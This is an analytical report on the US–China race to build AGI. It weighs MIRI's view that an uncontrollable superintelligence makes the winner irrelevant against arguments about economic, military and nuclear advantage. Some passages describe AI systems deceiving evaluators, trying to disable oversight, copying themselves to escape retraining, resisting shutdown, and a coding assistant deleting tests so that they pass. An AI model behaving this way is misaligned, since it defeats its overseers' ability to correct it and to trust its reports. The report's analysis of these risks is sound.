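# Does it matter who builds advanced AI first, and do its developers understand the danger?

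## The question and the terms it needs

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and then to go well past that. Both governments support and regulate the effort. People who have thought hard about where this leads disagree about whether it matters who builds it first.

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI far smarter than people will give its owner military supremacy, so democracies must build it before the Chinese Communist Party does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it doesn't matter which country builds it. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they answer "No" to the question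 *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They say nobody knows how to make such a system do what its operators intend, so it would kill everyone, including the people who built it.

A good part of the distance between them comes down to one number, the chance that the first such system escapes human control no matter who builds it. If that chance is 95 percent, the winner's identity can make a difference in at most one case out of twenty. If it is 5 percent, the identity can matter in nineteen. Yudkowsky and Soares grant, in answer to the question *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, that a reckless government might gamble if it believed the danger was only 5 percent. They deny that theory or evidence supports such a figure. (The arithmetic assumes that every builder runs the same danger. If one of them is more careful, and care helps, then identity matters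 for control as well.)

Arguments on this subject often treat three questions as one. Does it matter to the outcome who wins? Does competing to be first change the outcome, whoever wins, because haste makes the system less safe or because a frightened rival attacks? And do the developers understand what is at stake? A *developer* here means the company, government or joint project that builds a leading AI system, together with the people who run and staff it.

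Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant for the sake of argument that the winner could dominate the world and that a nation's security depends on who wins, but they still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. Aschenbrenner wants America to win but also fears a close contest, which he thinks would force both sides to drop their caution. Understanding the danger need not lead to restraint, because a developer who expects catastrophe but thinks a rival would cause a worse one has a reason to keep building.

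### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A single system that could replace a good tax lawyer, a good structural engineer and most other people who work at a desk would qualify. Definitions vary, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to do most cognitive tasks, but at the level of the most competent humans. The *2024 Report to Congress* by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, sets a higher standard, describing AGI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to what other writers call superintelligence, and the difference matters when evaluating a proposal for a government programme to build "AGI". Differing definitions also explain some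 of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect it within a decade, while a few maintain that it already exists.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might take an afternoon to solve a biology problem that whole institutes had worked on for a generation. Nobody has built one, so every claim about how it would behave is an inference.

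The step from AGI to superintelligence could be quick if AI systems take over the research that improves AI. Each advance would then speed up the next, a process called an *intelligence explosion*. If a company needs a year to build its next system, and each new system halves the time it takes to build its successor, all the later generations, however many there are, would arrive within the following year. No real process runs like that for ever, and sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies.

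The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". A state that could find and disable all its rivals' nuclear weapons before anyone fired them would probably have such an advantage.

*Lock-in* occurs when a state of affairs, such as one group's rule or one set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. Without it, domination might end when the dominator dies or loses interest. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would not have to worry, as past dictators did, that soldiers would refuse to shoot.

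*Alignment* means making an AI system act as its designers or users intend. If a user asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, an aligned assistant will fix the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. The intentions don't have to be good under this definition. A surveillance system that does exactly what a tyrant wants is aligned, so success at alignment makes it matter more who builds the system.

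*Loss of control* is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they would reject. For example, an operator might order a shutdown and discover that the system has copied itself onto computers in other countries.

*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Both camps are therefore arguing about existential risk. Yudkowsky and Soares fear extinction. Aschenbrenner also takes the technical dangers seriously, but much of his argument is about permanent tyranny.

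In this report, a *race* is development whose speed depends mainly on the aim of finishing before a rival. Companies that hurry products out to please customers are competing, but they are racing only if they would slow down without the rival.

### Who is building it

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) gives a short list of American AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI began as AI developers, while Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are technology giants that came to AI from other businesses. He regards the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

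Dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan also have their own model families. Many Chinese systems are *open-weight models*, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. The leading American developers mostly keep theirs private.

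New models come out so often that any ranking is out of date within weeks. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 since the start of the year. Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu also released new models in November, according to *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

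American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, apparently by months. In late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Tom's Hardware article that reports these scores, gives an estimated lag of up to nine months. In September, Mozilla had estimated three to six months for open-weight models. The scores call for some caution because Artificial Analysis had just changed the index's method, and the Chinese models did slightly worse on the benchmarks it added. The scores also cover only public models, not any that the companies run in-house.

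Governments mostly act through these companies. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Washington also restricts the chips that Chinese developers can get, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Beijing provides funding. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the spread of Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital, but this is an American committee's interpretation of a rival's motives, and its report also asks Congress to build an American alternative. China's own planners talk more about using AI than about supremacy. Xinhua quotes the country's main planning commission on AI for mines, work at height and disaster relief.

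### From a speculation to a policy

The question builds on an idea from 1965. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, after which people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good wrote about humanity as a whole, and the issue of rival builders was raised later.

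In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman at Oxford presented a mathematical model of teams that can develop AI faster by skimping on safety. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership. It combined the worry that advanced AI might escape its developers' control with the worry that it might give one of them supreme power.

For the next ten years this mainly concerned philosophers, AI researchers and a few company founders. Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024. That November, the USCC's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The commissioners wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give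 AI supplies a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority for orders. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Michael Kuiken, argued in an interview, Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. He said the commission had more or less left it to the executive branch to decide how to do this.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, replied within a day. In a statement, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he called an AGI race "a suicide race" and accused the commissioners of assuming, contrary to the science, that anyone could control the AGI they wanted to build.

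A month after the commission's proposal, Katzke and Futerman (2024) observed in *The Manhattan Trap* that it had not yet much influenced American military or industrial policy, and that most politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which need not involve rushing to build superintelligence. Political language has since moved closer to the commission's. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. At a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties backed keeping America's lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). By September, Donald Trump was proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The commission's second report after the proposal, published on 18 November 2026, again gave AI, chips and data security a leading place among its 30 recommendations, according to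 Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

It is much less clear whether China is racing towards the same goal. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could help start one.

### From the builder to the outcome

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while others do not gives a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security depends on who controls it; and someone else is racing or soon will be. The argument therefore requires that someone can control AGI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no one will be in control, the argument fails.

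Even if people can control the system, who builds it first matters little unless three conditions hold. First, the lead must bring lasting power. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers how the United States or China might lose influence as well as gain it as AGI arrives. Second, the developer's values must shape the system, or at least how its owners use it. Third, the possible winners must differ in ways that matter. An American lead would have to produce different results from a Chinese one, and whether the winner is a company, a government or a joint project of several states may matter just as much.

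Competition can change the result at several of these points. A developer that rushes may be unable to control what it has built, and a rival that expects to lose may strike first. Even a winner that avoids both dangers could gather power that is incompatible with the democracy it set out to protect, as Katzke and Futerman warn about the United States. Whether racing is worthwhile, even for the racer, depends on how these dangers compare with the benefits of winning. Developers will make that judgement first, so it matters what they know about the danger and why those who expect the worst keep building.

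## Why the winner may not matter if the system cannot be controlled

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it makes no difference which laboratory builds superintelligence first. They say that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue what its builders intend, and that one pursuing something else will take what it needs and resist interference. They also say that what it pursues does not depend on which country the laboratory is in.

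### The argument from alignment

Their institute, MIRI, makes its own case in *The Problem*, published in February 2025, and much of it concerns how developers make these systems. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. They can learn from a high score how the system behaved in training, but not what it would pursue elsewhere. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that crave sugar and fat. Those cravings were a decent guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

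MIRI distinguishes the problem of choosing a good goal (outer alignment) from the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system (inner alignment), and it considers inner alignment the more basic problem. It thinks developers are nowhere near being able to give a system a goal of their choosing. A dictator who wanted a machine devoted to himself would therefore face the same obstacle as a parliament that wanted one devoted to the public.

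Engineers normally solve problems of this kind by trial and error. MIRI argues that this would fail here because nobody would survive the error that engineers most need to learn from. Tests on weaker systems don't settle the matter either. A system that behaves well when it has no real chance to seize power may not do so once it has one, and behaving well until then is an obvious strategy for a system that would seize power later. The most important correction method in use trains systems to give answers that human raters like, which stops working once the raters can't understand the answers. In July 2023 OpenAI admitted that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence and announced a team to find better ones, which it disbanded ten months later.

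The claim that such a system would resist interference doesn't assume malice or human-like desires. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans when an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. A superintelligence that pursued almost any long-term goal as persistently would be more likely to achieve it with more resources, and less likely if people switched it off, changed its goal, or built a competitor. MIRI expects the system to treat humanity roughly as builders treat crabgrass on a construction site.

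Optimists sometimes reply by citing comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI points out that once people had cars, they slaughtered surplus horses for glue rather than continuing to "trade" with them.

None of these steps involves the builder's character. MIRI says the result is the same whether the builder is a private company, a military, a liberal democracy or a dictatorship. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." In *Aligned to whom?*, another page on the site, they call the question of whose values to load into a superintelligence "moot" because nobody can yet load any.

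In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a handful of companies, each running up to a million copies of its few best systems, so that about ten minds "get to decide almost everything". He would also say that nobody currently chooses the values of those minds, since alignment is unsolved, but if someone solved it, the choice of values would matter enormously.

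Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a ban with no exception for the well-intentioned. Their *Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would forbid member states from building superintelligence, prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations, and place any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) under international monitoring. A note to the draft compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They think hostile governments could accept such terms. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them, because it understands that nobody wins a nuclear war.

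### The fern and General Motors

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reaches a similar view of the race for partly different reasons. Governments that race assume that AGI is "controllable by the state that develops it" and adds to that state's power. He thinks both assumptions are probably wrong.

Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that combines autonomy, breadth and intelligence at or above the highest human levels. He accepts that people might manage AI of merely human ability, much as they manage other clever people. But he expects competition, and the ability of such systems to improve themselves, to lead to superintelligence, and he thinks the idea of control stops making sense at that point. He illustrates the problem with a chief executive whose whole staff works a hundred times faster than she does, so they have a hundred days for each day she spends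 on a decision. Superintelligence adds a mismatch in complexity, which Aguirre compares to putting a fern in charge of General Motors. The fern would not control the company even if the bylaws said "do what the fern wants".

Aguirre supports the analogy with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle about control systems. Roughly, it says that a controller needs as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways to vary. He says the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", which seems too strong. The law limits anyone who wants to govern a system in every detail. A taxi passenger chooses only the destination, and gets there without knowing how the engine works if the driver is honest. Humans, unlike ferns, can give instructions, so they might direct a superintelligence in this limited way if it reliably followed them. But the passenger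 can look out of the window to see where she is, while people might have no way to check a plan they could not understand.

So a lot still depends on alignment. Aguirre concedes that completely obedient AGI is conceivable but says nobody knows how to make it. He also thinks rival powers would have reason to attack anyone who seemed about to succeed.

His most useful point here is that if humanity loses control to AI, the United States government and the Chinese Communist Party would each lose control of their own country. A government that believed this would have as much reason to fear its own laboratories as its rival's.

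### The claim in numbers

A little algebra shows how much the argument proves. Let *p* be the chance that humans lose control of the first superintelligence, and count that outcome as worth 0. Let *V* be the value of the future if control holds. Both may depend on who builds the system. A win for developer A is then worth (1 − pA)VA, a win for B is worth (1 − pB)VB, and the gap between them is exactly:

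gap = (1 − average p) × (VA − VB) − (average V) × (pA − pB)

Multiplying out the brackets confirms this. The term with VA − VB is the part due to values. It measures how differently A and B would use a system they controlled, multiplied by the chance that they control it. The term with pA − pB is the part due to safety. It measures how much more likely one of them is to lose control, multiplied by how much there is to lose.

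The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. VA is 1 and VB is 0.6, so a world in which B keeps control is 60 percent as good as one in which A does.

| Chance of losing control | Worth of A's win | Worth of B's win | Part due to values | Part due to safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 for both | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 for both | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
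| A 0.10, B 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| A 0.30, B 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.32 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| A 0.90, B 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.072 | 0.094 |

If p is the same whoever builds the system, raising it from 0.10 to 0.95 cuts the gap from 0.36 to 0.02. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need p to be very high for every developer, though it can be below 1. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not step in. Since that extinction requires someone to build the system and lose control of it, their p must be at least as high. At 0.90, the gap in the example is 0.04. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, said in 2023 that the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe was probably between 10 and 90 percent. If those figures are used as values of p, the gap ranges from 0.36 to 0.04, so one researcher's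 uncertainty covers most of the difference between the two camps.

Even when the gap is only 0.02, someone who could choose only between A and B should still choose A, because under equal danger A's win is worth five-thirds of B's however large p becomes. As p rises, though, this choice matters less compared with other things one might do. At p = 0.95, reducing the danger of B's project by ten percentage points adds 0.06, three times as much as replacing B with A. At p = 0.10, the same reduction removes B's danger and again adds 0.06, but replacing B with A adds six times as much. This is why people with a high p talk about stopping while people with a low p talk about winning, even when they agree about which government they would rather live under.

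### Is the danger that high?

Many readers disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that they are "just wrong" and "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case". Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It is one of several critiques on 80,000 Hours' reading list about the book.

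MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which a model given secret instructions in training hid them during evaluation and reasoned (badly) about when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. Aguirre adds that systems under test have deceived evaluators about their goals, tried to disable oversight and copied themselves elsewhere to escape retraining. These results are some evidence for the conclusion, but not enough to establish it. Anthropic's researchers gave their model its secret instructions, so the experiment shows that a hidden aim can survive inspection, but not that training produces one by accident. Nor can we estimate p for a system far more capable than any tested from misbehaviour in these tests.

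The complaint about falsifiability also has some force. MIRI argues that good behaviour in weak systems proves little, and that the decisive test can happen only once, with everyone's life at stake. This is a fair reason to distrust reassurances, but it also makes it hard to see how anyone could establish a figure above 90 percent.

MIRI replies that ignorance of the details does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely, any more than a lottery ticket has an even chance of winning. It argues that most goals a superintelligence might have would leave no room for people, so a bad outcome is more likely. But training does not pick goals at random. It favours some over others, and MIRI itself says deep learning is "much less random than natural selection" at finding configurations that work. Counting possible goals can't settle the main disagreement, which is over how strongly training favours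 goals people could live with and whether those goals persist as the system becomes more capable.

An argument with several steps also becomes less probable with each uncertain step. Someone who gave four independent steps an 80 percent chance each should give all four together only a 41 percent chance, and at p = 0.41 the gap in the example is about 0.24. The authors would object to treating the argument as a series of independent steps that must all hold. MIRI stresses that a superintelligence could prepare many ways of taking over at once, and only one would have to work.

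Time to prepare could also lower p. In the comments on *The problem*, the version of MIRI's text on the forum LessWrong, one person judged a takeover a third as likely after allowing for a three-year window before superintelligence. That would reduce a p of 0.90 to 0.30 and widen the example's gap from 0.04 to 0.28. Another commenter, defending MIRI, replied that the overconfident people are those who think they know what the window will look like. Neither offered a measurement, and anyone modeling those years would have to guess how much useful safety work AI systems would do.

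### Is it equally high for everyone?

If two developers have identical values, any gap between them comes from the safety part of the formula. In the table's last row, with p at 0.90 and 0.99, safety accounts for over three-quarters of the gap. A win by the developer with better values can also be the worse outcome if its system is dangerous enough. If B's danger is 0.10, this happens once A's danger exceeds 0.46, even for someone who shares A's values completely.

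Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a developer's caution would not make enough difference. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they say no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without a catastrophe. They add that even if doing so safely were remotely possible, today's companies would bungle it, and that the more cautious ones are still reckless. Their example is Anthropic, which has a reputation for safety but has changed its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them. They also consider its plans vague.

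Only the argument about methods supports the conclusion that the winner is irrelevant. If current methods cannot work, p is near 1 for every developer. But some organisations are more competent than others, so if the problem is incompetence, p can differ between developers, and the measured differences in their safety practices become relevant. MIRI's own remedy also assumes that developers' conduct matters. MIRI thinks alignment may take several generations of researchers, which implies that a developer willing to wait that long would face better odds than one that starts next year. MIRI replies that a careful project can halt itself but cannot stop a careless one from continuing. This is a strong reason to want a ban, but in giving it MIRI concedes that developers are not all alike.

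### The cases that survive

Even a small chance of keeping control can matter if the controlled futures differ enough. The example supposed that B's future was 60 percent as good as A's. Someone who expects B to impose a permanent tyranny worse than extinction might instead set VB at −1. The gap at p = 0.95 would then be 0.10, five times as large as before. A more careful B would also be worse in this case, because it would be more likely to keep control of the system and impose the tyranny.

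Counting loss of control as worth 0 assumes that the uncontrolled future has the same value whoever builds the system. That value need not be 0. Aguirre thinks a world of powerful, uncontrolled AI might turn out to be good for the people in it, although it would no longer be theirs. If the value is the same for every developer, it does not affect the gap as long as p is also the same. But suppose a developer's training left some trace in a system it could not control, enough to make the uncontrolled future 0.05 better after A's win than after B's. At p = 0.95 this alone would add almost 0.05 to the gap, more than twice the 0.02 due to values, and the effect grows with p. The winner therefore matters little only if Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about sneezing is almost exactly right.

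Yudkowsky and Soares would still advise leaders not to dwell on the cases in which humanity survives. *Aligned to whom?* warns that treating superintelligence as a prize encourages everyone to race for it. If people ever can aim such a system, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest aiming it at the "coherent extrapolated volition" of all living humans, meaning roughly what people would agree on if they knew more and were more the people they wish they were. If every possible winner did that and kept control, VA and VB would be equal, and the part of the gap due to values would be zero at any p. But the proposal requires the ability to aim a superintelligence, which they think nobody has.

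## How being first could become lasting power

Suppose people can control advanced AI. Whoever builds it first will have a lead over rivals, perhaps of only a few months. A decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense is much more than such a lead, and it depends on what everyone else has. A system that could overpower every army of 2026 might be useless against a rival whose system was almost as good.

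Some argue that a short lead could grow into domination. AI systems would take over AI research, so the leader would pull further ahead. It would use its better systems to expand its economy and then its armed forces, and use those to stop anyone from catching up. Each stage depends on things the leader may not get.

### How months turn into years

A developer's lead could widen once its systems can do AI research by themselves. In a hypothetical example, developer A reaches this point six months before developer B, and A's research then goes four times as fast. By the time B reaches the same point and speeds up too, A has made progress that would have taken two years at the old pace. B is still six months behind in time, but the gap between their systems is four times as large as before, and it keeps growing if each advance speeds up research again.

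A fourfold speed-up is a moderate assumption in this literature. Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND bases the economic model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) on an earlier estimate that automation would make software progress three to six times as fast. Recent software progress has been worth a doubling of computing power about every six months. At that rate, A's lead is like having twice B's computing power before the speed-up and sixteen times as much after it.

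This requires software to improve quickly without much new hardware, because a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, by Sytsma's estimate. It also requires that further advances not become too hard to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work suggesting that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader has to work harder for each advance than a follower who can copy it. They leave open whether better algorithms would escape this limit. They add that the faster AI systems improve one another, the more likely people are to lose control of them, and that no state would have the advantage if that happened.

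### From better AI to a bigger economy

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that once AI solves robotics, economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that within a decade at most the leaders' output would dwarf everyone else's. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would produce half of world output in just under five years and nine-tenths in about fourteen. Aschenbrenner imagines such an economy producing billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, and thinks a decisive military advantage would not require "godlike advances".

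The leader might not have to fight. The essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without aggression or any breach of international norms. One of its arguments concerns superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. If two countries follow the same path a year apart and grow at a constant rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. If the rate keeps rising, the country that started earlier is always growing faster, so the ratio keeps increasing.

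Sytsma shows that a lead could also compound without an intelligence explosion. His model follows a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. Imitation and other forces make each gap fade. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen when

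β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

where β is how strongly wider use improves quality, ρ is how strongly better quality increases use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the two gaps would fade by themselves. In one of his examples both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, but β and ρ are 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so a temporary lead grows. In another, weak feedback gives 0.005 against 0.0625, and the follower catches up.

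Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values. These are his results after 20 years when investment responds quickly to differences in productivity.

| Initial head start | Forces favour catching up | Gap widens, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
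| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

The first column of percentages hardly changes. In this model, whether the gap grows depends on the strength of the feedback, and a longer head start makes a growing gap larger. Depending on that strength, a three-month lead could be enough for domination, or a two-year lead could make very little difference.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI. Sytsma instead drew each evenly from between 0 and 1, so their product averages 0.25, four times the 0.0625 on the other side in his example of fast-fading gaps. Much of the roughly 80 percent chance of a widening gap comes from that choice of ranges. He also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can deploy it reliably, which rules out loss of control.

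### Thieves and factories

A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's research if it can steal the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level cybersecurity scale whose top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and no quick fix would get them to 4 or 5. A follower that stole a model's trained parameters could erase most of the lead in a day if it had the hardware and skill to use them. A less ambitious follower can train its own model on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation.

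Theft matters because dominance may require a very large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of capability and suggest that a country might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at 15. They find this at least as plausible as what supporters of racing tend to assume, which is that at some level a one-level lead is enough. If a large lead is needed, each successful theft would undo it by bringing the rivals up to 28 or 29. They don't consider this argument conclusive, since AI might also help companies defend their networks, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

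If China reaches AGI first, the United States might try to steal the technology. Much of the CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, a national security aide to Joe Biden when Biden was vice-president, analyses that scenario. According to an Italian newspaper account, Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Stokes urges Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer Chinese systems or acquire the knowledge secretly. He adds that American intelligence agencies have not been organised for this kind of theft for decades. If that is sensible advice for the United States when it is behind, it is equally sensible for China.

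Stokes also rejects the idea that whoever has AGI first automatically gains supremacy. He considers five ways AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, military capability, loss of control, and wider political effects. Loss of control would weaken the country that built the AGI. The effects of the other four depend on what a country's government, companies and armed forces manage to do with the technology.

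Turning a lead in AI into military power can take a long time, as the political scientist James Fearon explains in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. An AGI might produce a brilliant idea for drone swarms, but people would still have to build factories, set up production and train units to use the drones. The people in the organisations doing this work want different things and don't tell one another everything they know. Fearon therefore thinks AGI may matter most militarily for whichever country best reorganises its defence industry, and he expects that to depend more on government and society than on the AGI.

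If domination requires billions of drones, the country with the second-best AI could have the advantage. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that the economic advantage comes from spreading AI through industry, where China is probably ahead. China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. For producing drones on that scale, those figures seem at least as relevant as benchmark scores.

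Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could answer that the delays come from human organisations, and that robots designed by superintelligence might build factories with very few humans involved. But the first robots would have to be built in existing factories, which would give rivals some time to respond.

### Would the loser still have nuclear weapons?

Fearon's main objection is that even a country with a vastly stronger army and economy would have difficulty dominating one that could destroy its cities. He intends this to apply to superintelligence as well as lesser systems. The objection would fail only if AI let its owner destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent fired any, or stop nearly every weapon the opponent fired.

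The attacker would need to find submarines, bombers, road-mobile missiles and buried stores, and destroy them at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it would have only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Better sensors might raise the 99 percent, but the defender can add decoys and act at random. No machine could predict what a commander would do if he decided by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the information.

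Fearon argues that states could also counter cyberattacks and missile defences. A state can disconnect its launch systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Even if an attacker cut the state's communications, the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with military force. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the shielded country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon writes that an AGI able to detect every smuggler would be remarkable.

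Even a small nuclear arsenal gives a country a lot of protection. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet neither China nor the United States could safely invade it. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its conventional forces are weaker. AGI might greatly strengthen a country's conventional forces without changing this.

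Fearon makes a good argument against the idea that superintelligence would soon make it safe to conquer China or the United States. He considers a few extraordinary powers that would make the argument fail, such as large-scale mind control. But he replies that if we assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to get it still makes little sense, because nobody could devise checks strong enough to trust even their own leaders with such powers.

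His argument still allows for other forms of dominance. Fearon accepts that early use of AGI could help a state take territory from the many countries without nuclear weapons, or take less vital territory that a nuclear power cares about, as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Defenders also need time to build decoys and secure their communications, and they might not have enough if the attacker made several years of progress in six months. Finally, deterrence protects a country's own territory but gives it no control over what happens elsewhere. If the United States or China produced nine-tenths of world output, it could decide how most of the world's resources, and perhaps those of space, were used without conquering the other.

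### The second arrival

If the United States built AGI first and China built it nine months later, the American lead would not by itself make the Chinese system less dangerous. If the Chinese system had even a small chance of disrupting American nuclear command, Washington would have to worry about it, even if its own system were better at disrupting China's. A rival rushing to catch up could also lose control of its system, and the consequences would not stay inside its borders. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from getting one.

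The leader therefore has to use its head start for something: to block the rival, bargain with it, or verify that it has stopped.

Blocking usually means withholding advanced chips, though some proposals go as far as sabotage or missile strikes. Export controls can delay a rival. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies concerned, argues that tighter controls and action against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies. Even if the policy worked perfectly, China would reach the same level one or two years later. To keep China below some level of capability permanently, the leader would also have to counter the effect of better algorithms, which let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without huge data centres.

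The leader might offer to share the benefits of AGI in return for a rival's restraint. But the rival would be giving up its best protection against domination in exchange for a promise that the leader's new power would make easy to break.

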